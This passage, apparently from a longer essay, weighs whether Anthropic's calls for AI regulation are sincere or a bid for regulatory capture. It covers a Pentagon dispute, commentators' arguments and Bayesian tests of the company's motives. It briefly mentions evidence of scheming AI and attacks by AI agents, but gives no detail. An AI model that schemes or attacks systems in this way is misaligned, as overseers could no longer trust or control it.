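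### Does wanting regulation mean accepting the Pentagon's demands?

After the designation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on Twitter that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. His post implies that Anthropic and its supporters wanted government power only when they expected to like the result. This charge of hypocrisy differs from the charge of regulatory capture, although the same people often make both.

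Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had spent years calling for more oversight of advanced AI, answered Andreessen in an episode recorded on 25 March. He argued that Andreessen had reduced a complicated subject to one scale, from less government control to more. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object if the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes to reopen them. In the same way, Wiblin could want safety standards for AI and oppose an attempt to force one company to permit domestic surveillance. He thought most people would have accepted it if the Pentagon had simply ended the contract.

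Wiblin's answer refutes the charge as Andreessen stated it. A safety law sets requirements for every company in advance, whereas Hegseth penalized one company after it had refused a contract term, so supporting the law doesn't commit anyone to accepting the penalties.

The distinction also helps defend some of Anthropic's opponents. Mowshowitz accused them of calling modest safety rules intolerable interference and then cheering when the government tried to take control of a private company's product. But a person can consistently oppose licensing for AI developers and think the military should set the terms on which it buys software.

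Other writers made a more serious argument from the same facts. The essayist Rohit Krishnan said that a company can't call its technology a major national security risk and then be surprised when the military wants unrestricted access to it. The economics writer Noah Smith called Hegseth a thug but sided with the department, because he thought no state could let a private company control something so powerful. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter *Stratechery*, argued that Anthropic had to accept a subservient position or expect the government to try to destroy it.

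Wiblin replied that a reaction can be predictable without being acceptable. He also doubted that fear of AI explained the Pentagon's conduct. He said officials who thought companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would have proposed laws for the whole industry and would not have offered Anthropic's competitors looser terms. Ball made a similar point to Krishnan, saying that the officials punishing Anthropic openly dismissed its ideas about AI safety. Krishnan answered that the officials only needed to believe the technology was useful and powerful. Ball thought this reasoning would let the government seize anything useful.

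Later events supported Krishnan's side of the argument. By June the White House had asked several AI companies for early access to new models and had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, partly because officials feared what such models could do. Wiblin was right that the government had shown no such general concern in March, but it developed one within three months. Krishnan and Takshashila were therefore better forecasters than they seemed in the spring. Anthropic could still foresee a seizure of power without consenting to it, so these events don't make it a hypocrite.

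Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, raised a separate objection about democracy. Even if a contract forbids attacks on innocent civilians, somebody has to decide who counts as a civilian, and Luckey wants elected leaders to decide, not a supplier. Wiblin granted that this could be a fair reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere. He also cited a poll by YouGov and *The Economist* in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wanted. The poll suggests the limits were popular, but it doesn't show who should interpret them.

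Anthropic's later draft bill required the government to persuade a court before blocking a model, which was consistent with the company's stand against the Pentagon. Anthropic lost Mowshowitz as an ally over this requirement. He took the risk of government abuse seriously, but he wanted officials to act before going to court because some mistakes with advanced AI can't be undone, and he thought Anthropic had put its business interests first. People who agree that the Pentagon abused its power can therefore still disagree about how much power a safety regulator needs.

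### Does the motive matter, or only the effect?

Alexander and Karpf both think Amodei means what he says, and their apparent disagreement about Anthropic seems to come from asking different questions. Alexander wanted to know whether he could trust Amodei's judgement, and a costly refusal is relevant to that. Karpf was asking who should write the rules for the industry, and he would not want Amodei to choose his own inspectors, however brave Amodei was in February.

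Critics sometimes switch between the two questions without noticing. Even if Landrith is right that the refusal was a performance, that wouldn't show whether Anthropic's preferred audits would hurt a startup. Hashim connects the questions more carefully, by testing the company's claim about its motives against the text of a rule. He describes Anthropic's image as that of a company that takes costly actions and seeks tough rules even against its own interests, and says the leaked draft makes that image unconvincing.

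Amodei answered Sacks and Baker in August mostly by discussing the effects of regulation. He said these depend on what a regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller ones. He mentioned exemptions based on revenue, spending and how advanced a model is. He also said AI concentrates economic power even without regulation, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing.

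Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, took Amodei's side on this point. Restaurants in San Francisco follow many rules, and large chains probably comply more easily than small ones, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Regulation and competition can therefore coexist. The comparison is less reassuring for the most advanced AI, where computing costs leave so few competitors that losing even one could matter. But those costs also limit how much regulation could be to blame, because a startup that can't afford to train a leading model won't build one under any rules.

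### Could anything refute the capture charge?

In some versions of the capture charge, almost any fact counts as confirmation. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* blames Anthropic's warnings for controls on advanced models, which hit Anthropic first, but still calls it "blindingly obvious" that the company is pursuing a capture scheme.

Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News has a similar problem. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months, resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Erickson noted that the first accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, through a fund that directs his giving. Coxon had also once held a scholarship from the foundation of another early investor, Dustin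 Moskovitz. Erickson concluded that Anthropic's owners were funding the movement that demands the company be regulated.

Shared donors are weak evidence of a plan, because people who fear AI have reason to fund both a cautious developer and its critics. An employee who says the company's products endanger everyone is also a poor choice for a scheme to enrich it just before a stock market listing. Erickson's case would be much stronger if he had messages showing that the investors arranged the publicity, but without them he is treating a public attack on Anthropic as evidence that Anthropic is scheming.

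The other Washington Examiner column, *Anthropic Armageddon*, argues more modestly that anyone with so much money at stake deserves some scepticism. This claim is easier to accept. It is a reason to start with low odds that Amodei is disinterested, though evidence could still raise them.

Among the critics, Sacks has come closest to naming such evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks told the two companies to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary, and to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or an approval process in return. He preferred to let product liability discipline them. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

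That test can't separate the two explanations, because a company that sincerely feared a race would also want rules for its rivals. Suppose a sincere company would ask for a framework with probability 0.9, and a company seeking capture with probability 0.95. An observer who began at even odds and saw Anthropic ask for one should raise the probability of capture only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

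Sacks offered a better test in October. He wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that the draft covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, and would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. Anthropic could meet that objection by raising the threshold or exempting small companies. If it refused both without a good safety reason, Sacks's case would be stronger.

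The tests that other commentators have proposed or implied are harder for Anthropic to pass.

| Commentator | Evidence that would count | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Rules that bind only true frontier companies | Anthropic promised to revise its draft, but not specifically on this point |
| Barrett | Anthropic slows its own work without waiting for others | It committed alone to outside evaluators, but not to a slowdown |
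| Karpf | By implication, Anthropic delays its stock market listing | It listed in November |
| Landrith | None found | |
| Takshashila | None found | |
| Alexander | By implication, Anthropic worries more about scheming AI as evidence of it grows | Amodei called for a slowdown in September, citing attacks by AI agents |
| Mowshowitz | None found in advance | He turned against Anthropic's policy work after the draft bill leaked |
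| Wiblin and Taylor | None found | |

Passing Barrett's test would be good evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but failing it is only weak evidence that it isn't. Suppose a sincere company would have a 10 per cent chance of slowing down alone, because it feared handing the lead to a less careful rival, and an insincere one would have a 2 per cent chance. An observer who began at even odds should then put the chance that Anthropic is sincere at about 83 per cent if it slowed down and about 48 per cent if it did not. Karpf's remark that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public" has the same limitation, since the listing also raised money that a sincere company might think it needed.

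Defenders have been no better than critics at saying in advance what would change their minds. Alexander's remark about research is at least a loose prediction, and the September essay is consistent with it. But an insincere company could have published the same essay.

Mowshowitz changed his assessment when new evidence appeared. In March he cited Anthropic's reluctance to support strong rules as a reason to clear it of capture, and in October he cited a weak draft bill as a reason to suspect its motives. The two judgements are consistent if the first was about burdening rivals and the second was about corrosive capture.

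Amodei has made the most specific promise on either side. In his December post, he said Anthropic would support the measures he had listed a week earlier, including mandatory audits and waiting periods to slow self-improving AI, and that this would soon become clear. He also said the company asks for the same things in private as in public. The October leak gives members of Congress and their staff a reason to check that claim, and they will be able to do so.
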